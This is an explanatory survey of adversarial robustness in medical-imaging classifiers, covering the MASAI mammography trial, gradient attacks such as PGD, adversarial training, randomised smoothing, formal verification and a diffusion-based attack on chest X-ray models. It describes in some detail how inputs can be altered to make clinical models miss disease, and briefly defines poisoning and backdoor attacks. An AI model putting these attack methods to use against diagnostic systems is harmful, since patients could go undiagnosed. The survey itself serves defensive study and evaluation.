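# Adversarial robustness and the reliability of machine learning in safety-critical decision support

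## Decision support, reliability and adversarial examples

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine learning model keeps its accuracy when an attacker alters its inputs to make it fail. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, in which changes too faint for a person to notice can turn a correct prediction into a confident wrong one. This matters for safety because people now use such classifiers to help make decisions where an error can injure someone. Most examples come from medicine. Researchers disagree about how robust these models need to be.

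### Advice and automation

A decision support system advises a person, who makes the decision. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports on MASAI, a randomised trial of such a system in Sweden's national breast screening programme. The trial compared standard practice, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, with reading supported by an AI model that scored each image from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Images scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scored 10 went to two, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The system also highlighted suspicious findings on the image, which The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* describes as detection support.

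Under full automation, the score alone would determine whether a woman came back for more tests. In MASAI, a radiologist read every image and could still judge it correctly when the score was wrong. But decision support was not fully separate from automation, because the score determined how many radiologists read each image. If an image's score fell from 10 to 9, it would lose its second reader without anyone having chosen that.

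The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and that were found before the next round or within two years of the last one. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives 1.55 per 1,000 women with the model and 1.76 without it. The 12% cut in AusDoc's headline is the difference between those rates, but the trial was designed to show that the new arrangement was not appreciably worse. epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening* reports that sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with the model and 73.8% without it, while specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. These results are good, but they apply to the images that one country's programme ordinarily produces,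 not to images that somebody has tampered with.

### What reliability covers

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), following an international standard, defines a reliable system in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) as one that performs as required, without failure, over a stated period and under stated conditions. For decision support, it is more useful to define reliability slightly more broadly, as how dependably a system either gives a correct output or safely withholds one under its conditions of use. A model that withholds a score for a blurred mammogram has not failed, provided that the image then goes to a radiologist.

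Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, divide reliability into five properties that a developer can measure separately. The most familiar is accuracy on new data from the same source as the training data, such as next month's mammograms from the same clinics and machines. Another is accuracy under distribution shift, when the data a model is used on differs from the data it was trained on. Winkler, Zsidai and colleagues (2025), in *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, give an invented example of shift. A developer trains a model to predict infection after a knee replacement and recommend whether to treat, using data from one private hospital's patients, who are mostly young and healthy. A public hospital with much sicker patients adopts the model, and its recommendations become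 misleading. Winkler and colleagues add that most existing models for this infection have not been validated outside the setting where they were developed.

Adversarial robustness is another of the five. It differs from accuracy under shift because an attacker alters the images deliberately to exploit the model's weak points, whereas the changes caused by a new scanner or a new population are not aimed at them.

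Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model assigns a 2% chance of cancer to each of 1,000 women based on their mammograms, about 20 of them should turn out to have it. The remaining property is detecting inputs outside the model's domain, such as a chest X-ray sent to the mammography system by mistake. Winkler and colleagues describe a less obvious case, a knee scan distorted by metal implants from earlier surgery. The system should detect that the image is abnormal and alert a person, although they warn that frequent alerts lead to alarm fatigue.

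Corso and colleagues score each of the five properties between 0 and 1 and average the scores. This makes models easy to compare, but it defines resistance to attack as one fifth of reliability, so a model with no resistance to attack and perfect scores on the other four properties would still score 0.8. NIST instead lists adversarial examples as a security concern, along with data poisoning and model theft. Under NIST's scheme, a mammogram model could be reliable in its expected conditions of use and also insecure, and a hospital would have to decide separately whether the insecurity mattered.

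### How an adversarial example arises

An image classifier is a mathematical function that takes the brightness values of an image's pixels, computes a score for each possible answer and returns the answer with the highest score. Each possible image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel. The points where the prediction changes from "cancer" to "no cancer" form a surface called the decision boundary, and the distance from an image to the nearest point on that boundary is the image's margin. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that the model gets it wrong. The alteration is usually small enough that the true answer stays the same. For example, a radiologist would still see the tumour in an altered scan, but the model would predict "no cancer" because the image is now on the other side of the boundary.

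Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network return a label of their choosing, while keeping every pixel within its valid range. The exact solution is hard to compute for a neural network, so they approximated it with an optimisation routine. The search succeeded on every sample they tried, in every network they studied. In one set of demonstrations, AlexNet classified a series of photographs correctly but labelled all of them "ostrich" after changes that a viewer could hardly see.

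Their comparison with random noise is more informative than the ostrich examples. On handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the images barely readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Deliberate changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. The direction of the change mattered far more than its size, so a model's accuracy on noisy images is weak evidence of how it will perform against an attacker.

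Research on attacks against learning systems predates the term "adversarial example". In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) trace it back to 2004 and insist that a claim of robustness means nothing without a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. In breast screening, one attacker might want only to turn "cancer" into "no cancer" while another might accept any error, and a defence could stop one but not the other.

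The usual way to limit what the attacker can change is a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change that the threat model allows. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the attacker's problem as a maximisation:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters, and L the loss, a number that grows as the prediction moves away from the correct label. Ordinary training adjusts θ to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps θ fixed and adjusts the image to raise it. Both can use the gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss changes fastest. A simple attack takes one step in a direction set by the signs of the gradient's entries. A stronger one takes many small steps and returns to the permitted region whenever a step leaves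 it. Adversarial training, the best-known defence, trains the model on the images that such attacks produce.

The bars in ‖δ‖ stand for a norm, a measure of the size of the change. The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes at each pixel. The L∞ norm is the largest change at any single pixel. Changing each of 10,000 pixels by 0.01 gives an L2 norm of 1 and an L∞ norm of 0.01. Changing a single pixel by 1, from black to white, gives 1 for both norms. A small L∞ budget therefore allows a faint change across the whole image but rules out a large change to any one pixel.

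Neither norm describes what a real attacker would do. An attacker with access to a hospital's images could paste in a lesion or erase one, which is a large change to a small area and falls outside any small L∞ budget. Carlini and colleagues concede that such budgets match real threats poorly, but defend them because a model that fails within one will almost certainly fail under more realistic threats too. A bad score under an L∞ budget is therefore fairly strong evidence of a problem. But a model that does well under the budget can still fail under realistic threats, so a good score is weak evidence of safety in a hospital.

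An attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes white-box attackers, who know the whole system and can compute the gradient directly, from black-box attackers, who know little or nothing about how it was built and may only be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. Gray-box attackers fall in between and might know the model's design but not its parameters. With enough queries, a black-box attacker can estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and recording how the output changes. This is much easier when the system returns exact probabilities than when it returns only a score from 1 to 10.

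An attacker can also build a substitute model and alter images to fool it, hoping that they will fool the target too. Szegedy and colleagues found that images altered to defeat one small digit classifier caused an error rate of 6.6% in a larger one of the same type, and images altered to defeat the larger one caused an error rate of 20.3% in the smaller. Random noise of greater size caused no errors in either. Since the transfer is only partial, keeping a model secret offers some protection, but Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. An attack designed with that knowledge is called an adaptive attack.

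Altering inputs is different from poisoning training data. In a poisoning attack, as Vassilev and colleagues define it, the attacker interferes while the model is being trained, for instance by adding mammograms with false labels to the training set, and the resulting model is defective. An adversarial example leaves the model unchanged and exploits a weakness that ordinary training produced. In a backdoor attack, which combines the two, the attacker uses poisoned data to train the model to respond to a particular pattern and later adds that pattern to an input. Clean training data protect against poisoning but not against altered inputs.

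### A linear example

Even a linear model shows the effect. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, each a brightness between 0 and 1. The model multiplies each brightness by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant to get a score s, called the logit. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), turns the logit into a probability of cancer. Suppose some weights are 0.01 and the rest are −0.01, and one woman's image has a logit of 0.5. The probability is then 0.62, so with a threshold of one half the model reports cancer.

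An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.01 can darken each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and brighten each pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount, assuming that no pixel is already at the end of its range. Each change lowers the logit by only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, but all 10,000 changes together lower it by 1.0, from 0.5 to −0.5. The probability of cancer drops to 0.38, and the model classifies the image as showing no cancer. No pixel has changed by more than about two and a half of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary 8-bit image. Half the budget would have brought the logit to zero, so this image's margin is 0.005 in the L∞ norm.

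Random changes of the same size would have had almost no effect. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down, about half the changes raise the logit and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. The typical net shift in the logit is 0.01, a hundredth of the attacker's, and the probability stays at 0.62.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the general rule that an attacker can shift the logit by ε × m × n, where n is the number of features and m is the average size of the weights. The L∞ size of the change stays at ε however many features there are, but its effect adds up across all of them. Larger models tend to have smaller individual weights, so the shift grows more slowly, but it still grows. With a million pixels and weights of 0.001, an attacker with ε = 0.01 could shift the logit by 10.

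Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. The attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The budget of 0.25 allowed visible changes, which they justified by arguing that people can still read the digits easily. A budget of 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, was enough to change how a deep network called GoogLeNet classified a photograph.

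They went on to argue that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because they behave too much like linear models. Later evidence has weakened that argument. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined deep networks along the line from an ordinary input to its adversarial counterpart. The two inputs did not lie in the same linear region, and the network was markedly less linear in the attack direction than in a random one. The one-step attack can still succeed in such a network because it only requires the loss to rise along the chosen direction. The arithmetic above shows that a large number of inputs is sufficient to create adversarial examples, but it does not fully explain why deep networks have them.

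### Where the views divide

One view is that every model in safety-critical decision support should withstand the worst change to its input within a stated budget, whether or not anyone is likely to attack it. A second view is that the requirement should depend on the conditions of use, so developers should make models resistant to attack where someone has the access and motive to attack them, and elsewhere would do better to work on distribution shift and ordinary error. A third view is that robustness is not required if the system can detect its unreliable outputs and abstain, either by withholding them or by referring the case to a person.

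Carlini and colleagues list defending against an actual attacker and measuring worst-case behaviour as separate reasons for studying robustness, and much of the dispute is about how far the second reason holds without the first. If training against attacks also made a mammogram model more accurate at an unfamiliar hospital, a general requirement to train this way would benefit patients whom nobody ever targets. But if it reduced accuracy on ordinary images, the requirement would cause missed cancers while guarding against an attack that might never come. The case for flagging inputs depends on whether the warning still appears when an attacker has designed the input to suppress it. All of these views also rest on an assumption about whether the radiologist will notice a score that makes no sense or accept it.

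## The case for worst-case robustness as a general requirement

Suppose a mammogram model changes its answer from "cancer" to "no cancer" after a change to the image that no radiologist could see. The image still contains everything a radiologist would use to find the tumour, so the model's answer must have depended partly on something else. People who want every model in safety-critical decision support to withstand worst-case changes regard this dependence as a defect. In their view, an attack only reveals the defect, which can also harm patients whose images nobody has altered.

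*Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that involved no attacker. A skin cancer classifier approved for use in Europe had learned to associate surgeons' skin markings with melanoma, which raised its false positive rate by 40% in a test on outside data.

Another argument for requiring worst-case robustness is that it also covers accidental changes. If no change within a budget alters a prediction, then no scanner noise, rounding or image compression within that budget alters it either, so the developer doesn't have to guess which of these will occur. The guarantee doesn't cover larger changes, though, and a new scanner can easily change an image by more than the small budgets that researchers usually test.

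### Features that predict but break

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offer the best-known account of what fragile models depend on. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. Let the label y be +1 for "cancer" and −1 for "no cancer". A feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, which means that the feature tends to point to the right answer. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even when an attacker picks the worst allowed change for each image:

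E[ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y·f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this condition. For example, suppose y·f(x) averages 0.3 for some faint texture, and an attacker can lower it by 0.5 on every image. The average falls to −0.2, so the texture now predicts the wrong label. Ordinary training rewards a model for using any feature that predicts the label, whether or not an attacker can reverse it.

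Ilyas and colleagues tested this account on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each training image very slightly so that an ordinary network would assign it to a different, randomly chosen class, then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled, with dogs called cats, for example. A new network trained only on these images correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary test photographs, compared with 95.3% for a network trained normally and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, every image of a given class received the same wrong label, so a network that relied on the visible features would consistently choose the wrong class. The new network still got 43.7% right. The tiny alterations must have carried real information about the classes.

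They also ran the reverse experiment, building a training set that kept, as far as possible, only the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on this set produced a network with good accuracy and considerable resistance to attack. Fragility therefore depends on the data as well as the training method.

These results support part of the case for a general requirement, because they show that ordinary training leads models to use signals that people can't see and attackers can reverse. But the signals also predict the right answer, so it goes too far to call them unrelated to the disease. An invisible pattern in a mammogram could be a real sign of cancer that radiologists have never learned to see. It could also be the trace of a scanner at a clinic that treats sicker patients. The CIFAR-10 experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities, because its test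 photographs came from the same source as its training photographs. The difference would matter at another hospital, where a real sign of cancer would still help the model but a trace of the scanner would mislead it.

Researchers also dispute how much the account explains. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have other causes, and cite some that Preetum Nakkiran constructed without using non-robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in the ordinary sense, arguing that a model should be able to learn good representations from useful features alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small pieces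 of visible features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. In a mammogram, the equivalent might be a fragment of a tumour's edge.

A general robustness requirement could make a model less accurate on ordinary images if the model's fragility comes from predictive features, because developers might have to remove those features to meet it. If the fragility comes from bugs, developers could remove it without losing anything that helps diagnosis.

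### What blurring took from radiologists and from networks

Makino and colleagues looked for such signals in mammograms. They blurred the images with a filter that removes fine detail, using nine levels from no blur to severe. Ten radiologists each read the same 720 exams once, with a random level of blur for each exam, and judged whether each breast contained a malignant lesion. Five networks read every exam at every level. Since each radiologist saw each exam at only one level, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate the missing readings. They measured how blur affected both the confidence of the predictions and how well they separated malignant cases from the others.

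The results depended on the type of lesion. Blurring hides microcalcifications, which are tiny specks of calcium. In these cases, both the radiologists and the networks became less confident and worse at distinguishing malignant lesions from others. On soft-tissue lesions, such as masses, blurring barely affected the radiologists, but the networks still got worse on both measures. The networks had been using fine detail that the radiologists didn't need.

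Some of that detail was outside the areas that radiologists found suspicious. Seven radiologists marked up to three of the most suspicious regions on each image in 120 of the exams. For soft-tissue lesions, blurring only the area outside those regions hurt the networks about as much as blurring the whole image. This is fairly direct evidence that a medical model can rely on signals outside what a radiologist would consider the lesion.

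The study is weaker evidence for requiring resistance to attack. Its exams included only 30 malignant soft-tissue lesions, and it reports statistical measures of separation rather than numbers of missed cancers. Blur is also not an attack, since nobody chose it to fool a particular model. Most importantly, training networks on blurred images removed most of the soft-tissue problem. These networks separated malignant from non-malignant cases about as well as networks trained on sharp images did on unblurred images. Coarser signs of the lesions had always been available, and the networks learned to use them without adversarial training. Retraining helped much less with microcalcifications, because blur had destroyed information that the networks needed.

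### Robustness in safety engineering

Engineers who certify aircraft, trains and cars already demand robustness without asking whether anyone will attack. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, written for a working group from those industries, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) cite DO-178C, the standard for airborne software. It defines robustness as the extent to which software keeps operating correctly despite abnormal inputs and conditions. Applying this idea to machine learning, they argue that a model should be robust to natural disturbances such as sensor noise, to invalid data from a failing sensor, and to pixels that someone has altered to fool it, even though they leave cybersecurity outside their scope.

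Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, take a similar position. They reviewed 217 papers published between 2015 and 2020, mainly with transport in mind, and treat robustness as one of the main pillars of certification. They exclude security threats from the review but discuss adversarial examples at length, because people would expect a model to be right on such inputs.

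This is a good precedent for the general requirement, but conventional certification depends on engineers first specifying the abnormal conditions that the software must handle and then testing it against them. Delseny and colleagues say that the harder problem for machine learning is the disturbances nobody has specified. A perturbation budget is a kind of specification, but researchers choose budgets largely for mathematical convenience. Neither review gives a value of ε that a medical model should meet, and Tambon and colleagues found that no certification method for machine learning yet existed.

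### Adversarial training

The main way to meet such a requirement is adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues put the attacker's maximisation inside the developer's problem, which is to find the parameters θ that minimise the resulting loss, averaged over the training data:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Training alternates between the two problems:

1. Take a batch of training images and move each one to a random point within the budget.
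2. Compute how the loss depends on each pixel, and change every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a pixel is now further than ε from its original value, move it back to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times.
5. Adjust θ to lower the loss on the altered images, using their correct labels, and go on to the next batch.

Steps 2 to 4 are the inner loop, which is called projected gradient descent (PGD) even though it increases the loss here. Step 3 is the projection. If an attacker can reverse a feature within the budget, the inner loop will reverse it, and a model that relies on that feature will have a high loss. Step 5 therefore pushes the model away from non-robust features.

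The method only works if the inner loop finds changes close to the worst ones. This is hard to guarantee for a neural network, because the loss has many separate peaks within the budget. Mądry and colleagues started the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended in different places but at very similar values of the loss. They concluded that other gradient-based attacks would be unlikely to do much better, but accepted that isolated higher peaks could exist.

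Trained on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 out of 255 brightness levels and seven steps in the inner loop, their network got 87.3% of unaltered images right and 45.8% right under a 20-step attack. This was a large improvement for the time, but they called the result far from satisfactory. They also found that a robust model needs to be large. Small networks trained against a strong attack ended up giving the same answer for every image.

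Adversarial training takes a lot of compute because each step of the inner loop requires a forward and backward pass through the network. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) estimates that the usual ten steps increase training compute about tenfold. A model that normally takes two days to train would take nearly three weeks.

Developers can reduce the total by starting from a network already trained on a large general dataset. This also suits medical imaging, where data are often scarce. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* compared 240 ways of doing this on each of six datasets. Convolutional networks, an older design, often did best when they had first been trained on large sets of labelled images. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, did better overall than the original method. It trains the model to classify the unaltered image correctly and penalises it when its predictions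 for the altered and unaltered images differ.

### Measuring robustness

The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly both unaltered and under every attack the evaluator tries. This figure is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, because a better attack may find harmful changes that the others missed.

A network's measured robustness can depend heavily on the attack used to test it. Mądry and colleagues' network was 56.1% accurate on CIFAR-10 under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps and 45.8% under twenty. An evaluator who used only the one-step attack would have overstated its robustness by about ten percentage points. The error can be far larger for networks trained on one-step attacks, because at large budgets these networks learned to handle that attack but had no resistance to PGD.

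Mądry and colleagues also point out a published result that couldn't have been right. Another team had reported 70% accuracy against a one-step attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.7 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square, which no model can classify, but the one-step attack failed to find this simple change.

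Some defences cause this kind of failure by disrupting the gradient that attacks use to find harmful changes, although those changes still exist. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBENCH*, note that early defences often failed once attackers adapted to them. The same problem persists in medical imaging. Loughzali, Reki and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, tested six defences for tokenizers, which convert a scan into a sequence of codes for another model to use. None fixed every weakness, and several failed against attacks adapted to them.

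Loughzali and colleagues also found that the same tokenizer could look robust or fragile depending on how the next model used its codes. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen diseased case above a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the model gets every comparison wrong. One attack reduced the AUC from 0.954 to 0.000 when a classifier read an image rebuilt from the codes, but only from 0.919 to 0.744 when the classifier read the codes directly. Another attack showed the opposite pattern, with an AUC of 0.923 for the rebuilt image and 0.239 for the codes. A robustness requirement would therefore have to apply to the whole system a hospital uses, because testing one component could miss the failure.

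To make weak tests less likely, researchers now commonly use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, some of which use the model's gradient and others only its outputs. The gradient attacks set their own step sizes, so a developer can't weaken them by choosing poor settings. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* used AutoAttack in 2025, with perturbation limits that included 4/255 in the L∞ norm and 2.0 in the L2 norm. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its rankings are for everyday photographs, so a high position doesn't show that a training method will work on mammograms. A fixed set of attacks also can't replace an attack designed for an unusual defence.

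### Certificates from randomised smoothing

Certified robustness avoids the problem of weak attacks by proving that no change within the budget alters the prediction. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) showed how to do this for any classifier that performs well on noisy images.

The method replaces the original classifier f with a smoothed classifier g. To classify an image x, g makes many copies of it and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. It runs f on each copy and returns the most common label. Suppose f returns "cancer" with probability pA on these noisy copies, and the next most likely label with probability pB.

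The noisy copies form a cloud around the image. An attacker who changes the image by a distance r in the L2 norm moves the centre of the cloud by r. If r is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the probabilities can't change much.

To find the largest possible change, consider every classifier that gives "cancer" a probability of pA before the attack. A result from statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, identifies the one that loses the most. Its "cancer" region is everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's direction. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and let Φ⁻¹ be its inverse. The flat boundary is σΦ⁻¹(pA) from the original image. The attack moves the image r closer to it, which lowers the probability of "cancer" to

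Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ)

By the same reasoning, the probability of the other answer can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). "Cancer" remains the most common answer as long as

Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ > Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ

Solving for r gives the certified radius:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Suppose σ = 0.25, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so R = 0.125 × 4.65 ≈ 0.58. No change with an L2 norm below 0.58 can alter the smoothed model's answer for this image, whatever attack produces it.

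How much change an L2 radius of 0.58 allows per pixel depends on the size of the image. Changing every pixel of a 100 by 100 image by one grey level out of 255 gives an L2 norm of 0.39, which is within the certified radius. The same invisible change to a million-pixel image gives a norm of 3.9, which exceeds it. Small visible changes can also exceed the radius. Darkening a 10 by 10 pixel patch by a tenth of the brightness range gives a norm of 1.0, and such a change might hide a small lesion.

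More noise gives a larger radius if pA and pB stay the same, but they usually change because noise also obscures the features the model uses. In mammography, microcalcifications would probably be among the first features to disappear. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy at a radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. At the time, no other certified defence was feasible at that scale.

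The certificate has other limits. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains that ordinary Gaussian smoothing covers only changes within an L2 radius, which is the same in every direction, although researchers have extended it to other shapes. The guarantee is also probabilistic, because a hospital would have to estimate pA by sampling. To be 99.9% confident that pA is at least 0.99, it would have to run the model on nearly 700 noisy copies of one image and get the same answer every time.

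A certificate also shows only that the answer is stable, and a stable answer can be wrong. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses this to measure attack strength. It takes an image altered to fool a smoothed classifier and calculates the certified radius around it, within which the classifier will keep giving the same wrong answer. If someone altered a mammogram before the hospital received it, the system could report "no cancer" with a valid certificate. A certificate also can't help when a model has never learned to recognise a type of tumour.

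### Formal verification

Formal verification can prove that the network itself is robust, without adding noise. A simple method calculates the range of values that each part of the network can produce when the pixels vary within the budget. The linear model described earlier gave one woman's image a logit of 0.5. If each of the 10,000 pixels can change by up to 0.004, the logit can change by up to 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.004 = 0.4, so it stays between 0.1 and 0.9. Because the logit stays above zero, no change within the budget can alter the model's answer of "cancer".

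For a linear model, this range is exact. In a deep network, the error grows with each layer, and the range soon becomes too wide to prove anything. Exact methods exist, but Mao and colleagues report that the computation required by the best verifiers grows exponentially with network size. Certified training can make the proofs easier by training the network to keep these ranges narrow. Mao and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on CIFAR-10, where the same network reached 91.3% accuracy with ordinary training. The certified training figures below are for a method called MTL-IBP.

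| L∞ budget | Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Adversarial (PGD) | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0% |
| 2/255 | Certified | 78.8% | 67.7% | 64.4% |
| 8/255 | Adversarial (PGD) | 78.7% | 35.9% | about 0% |
| 8/255 | Certified | 54.3% | 36.0% | 35.4% |

The zeros mean that the verifier couldn't complete a proof for any of the first ten images in the 1,000 seconds it had for each, not that adversarial training failed. At the larger budget, certified training provided proofs for about as many images as the adversarially trained network classified correctly under attack, but its accuracy on unaltered images was 24 percentage points lower. A hospital probably wouldn't accept that loss in exchange for a proof about changes of 8/255. Verifying a network that reads full mammograms would also be much harder than verifying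 one that classifies these small photographs.

### An attack outside the pixel budget

All of these methods assume an attacker who can change pixel values only by a limited amount. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, August 2026) argues that this assumption can understate how vulnerable a clinical model is. The attack uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to search for a redrawn X-ray that the classifier gets wrong but that still looks like a plausible X-ray of the same patient. Like PGD, it has access to the classifier's gradient, but its images are limited by what the generator can produce rather than by a fixed limit on each pixel.

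They tested three common network designs on two tasks, detecting atelectasis (a partial collapse of the lung) and identifying 15 chest diseases at once. They compared their attack with a one-step attack, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small change that causes an error. The table gives the AUC in each case.

| Task | Network | Unaltered | One-step | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | Diffusion |
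|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | DenseNet | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Atelectasis | ResNet | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Atelectasis | EfficientNet | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| 15 diseases | DenseNet | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| 15 diseases | ResNet | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 15 diseases | EfficientNet | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.44 |

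The ResNet atelectasis model is the best example for their argument. Someone who tested it only with PGD would have seen the AUC fall from 0.76 to 0.75 and might have called the model robust, but the diffusion attack reduced the AUC to 0.56. The diffusion attack's images also looked more like the originals than the other attacks' images. A clinician's reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the altered atelectasis images, so in nearly all of these cases the model was responding to changes that didn't matter to the clinician.

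The evidence is weaker for the 15-disease task, where the clinician's reading changed for about a quarter of the images. The attack may have altered the visible signs of disease in those images, so a change in the model's answer wasn't necessarily an error. The older attacks had also reduced all three networks to little better than guessing, so the new attack revealed little that an ordinary test would have missed. Pal and colleagues say future work should use several radiologists.

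The older attacks may also have been weaker than they could have been. PGD did less damage than the one-step attack in three of the six comparisons, although more steps should normally make an attack stronger. Loughzali and colleagues used PGD directly on classifiers for three kinds of medical image, including chest X-rays, and reduced the AUC to zero at every budget they tried. A better PGD test might therefore have shown that the ResNet model was vulnerable too. The comparison also lacks a control in which the generator redraws the X-rays without attacking the classifier. Redrawing alone could explain some of the drop in AUC, but probably not a drop to 0.39, since ordinary damage to an image would tend to bring the AUC to around 0.5, the level of random guessing.

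Pal and colleagues then tried several defences. The undefended results they report match those for EfficientNet on the 15-disease task. Smoothing or compressing the images before classification barely helped. Adversarial training raised the AUC under the diffusion attack from 0.44 to 0.49 with 50% altered images and to 0.54 with 75%. Under PGD, it raised the AUC from 0.50 to 0.58 with 50% and to 0.60 with 75%. All of these are well below the undefended model's 0.80 on unaltered images.

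This was a limited test of adversarial training. Pal and colleagues added altered images to the training set and retrained the classifier, whereas Mądry and colleagues' method generates new altered images against the current model at every step. The full method might have done better, but it would have needed much more computation. A developer could meet a general requirement that covered only pixel budgets and still have a model that fails on a realistic-looking X-ray. If the requirement also covered attacks like this one, developers would need a better defence than any that Pal and colleagues tested.

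## The case for matching robustness to the conditions of use

To use the diffusion attack on a hospital's chest X-rays, someone would need the classifier's gradient, a way to replace a patient's real image with a redrawn one, and a reason to do it. People who want to match robustness to the conditions of use expect few medical models to face such an attacker. They argue that reliability concerns the inputs a system will receive, and that an altered image nobody submits can't harm a patient, so any accuracy a developer gives up to resist such images is wasted.

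Medical researchers also use "robustness" to mean resistance to blurred images, missing data, wrongly labelled training examples and unfamiliar hospitals. On this view, these problems come first because they arise without an attacker. Where someone does have the motive and access to alter inputs, the model should resist whatever changes that person could make.

### Knowledge and remote possibilities

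Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, gives a philosophical argument for this position, starting from the claim that accuracy is not enough. Suppose a hospital trains a model to detect Covid-19 from chest X-rays and takes the positive and negative images from different collections. The model learns to use the space above patients' shoulders, which happens to differ between the collections. It might still be right most of the time, but a doctor who relied on it would be right partly by luck, like someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock. Vandenburgh concludes that a model deserves trust only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct.

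Many philosophers hold that a belief counts as knowledge only if it could not easily have been false, which they call the safety condition. Suppose the Covid model also mistakes SARS for Covid. Where SARS is very rare, a doctor can still learn from the model that a patient has Covid. In a hospital with many SARS patients, a doctor can't, even when the diagnosis is correct, because the patient could easily have had SARS and the model would have given the same output. The model is the same in both places, so whether it provides knowledge depends partly on where people use it.

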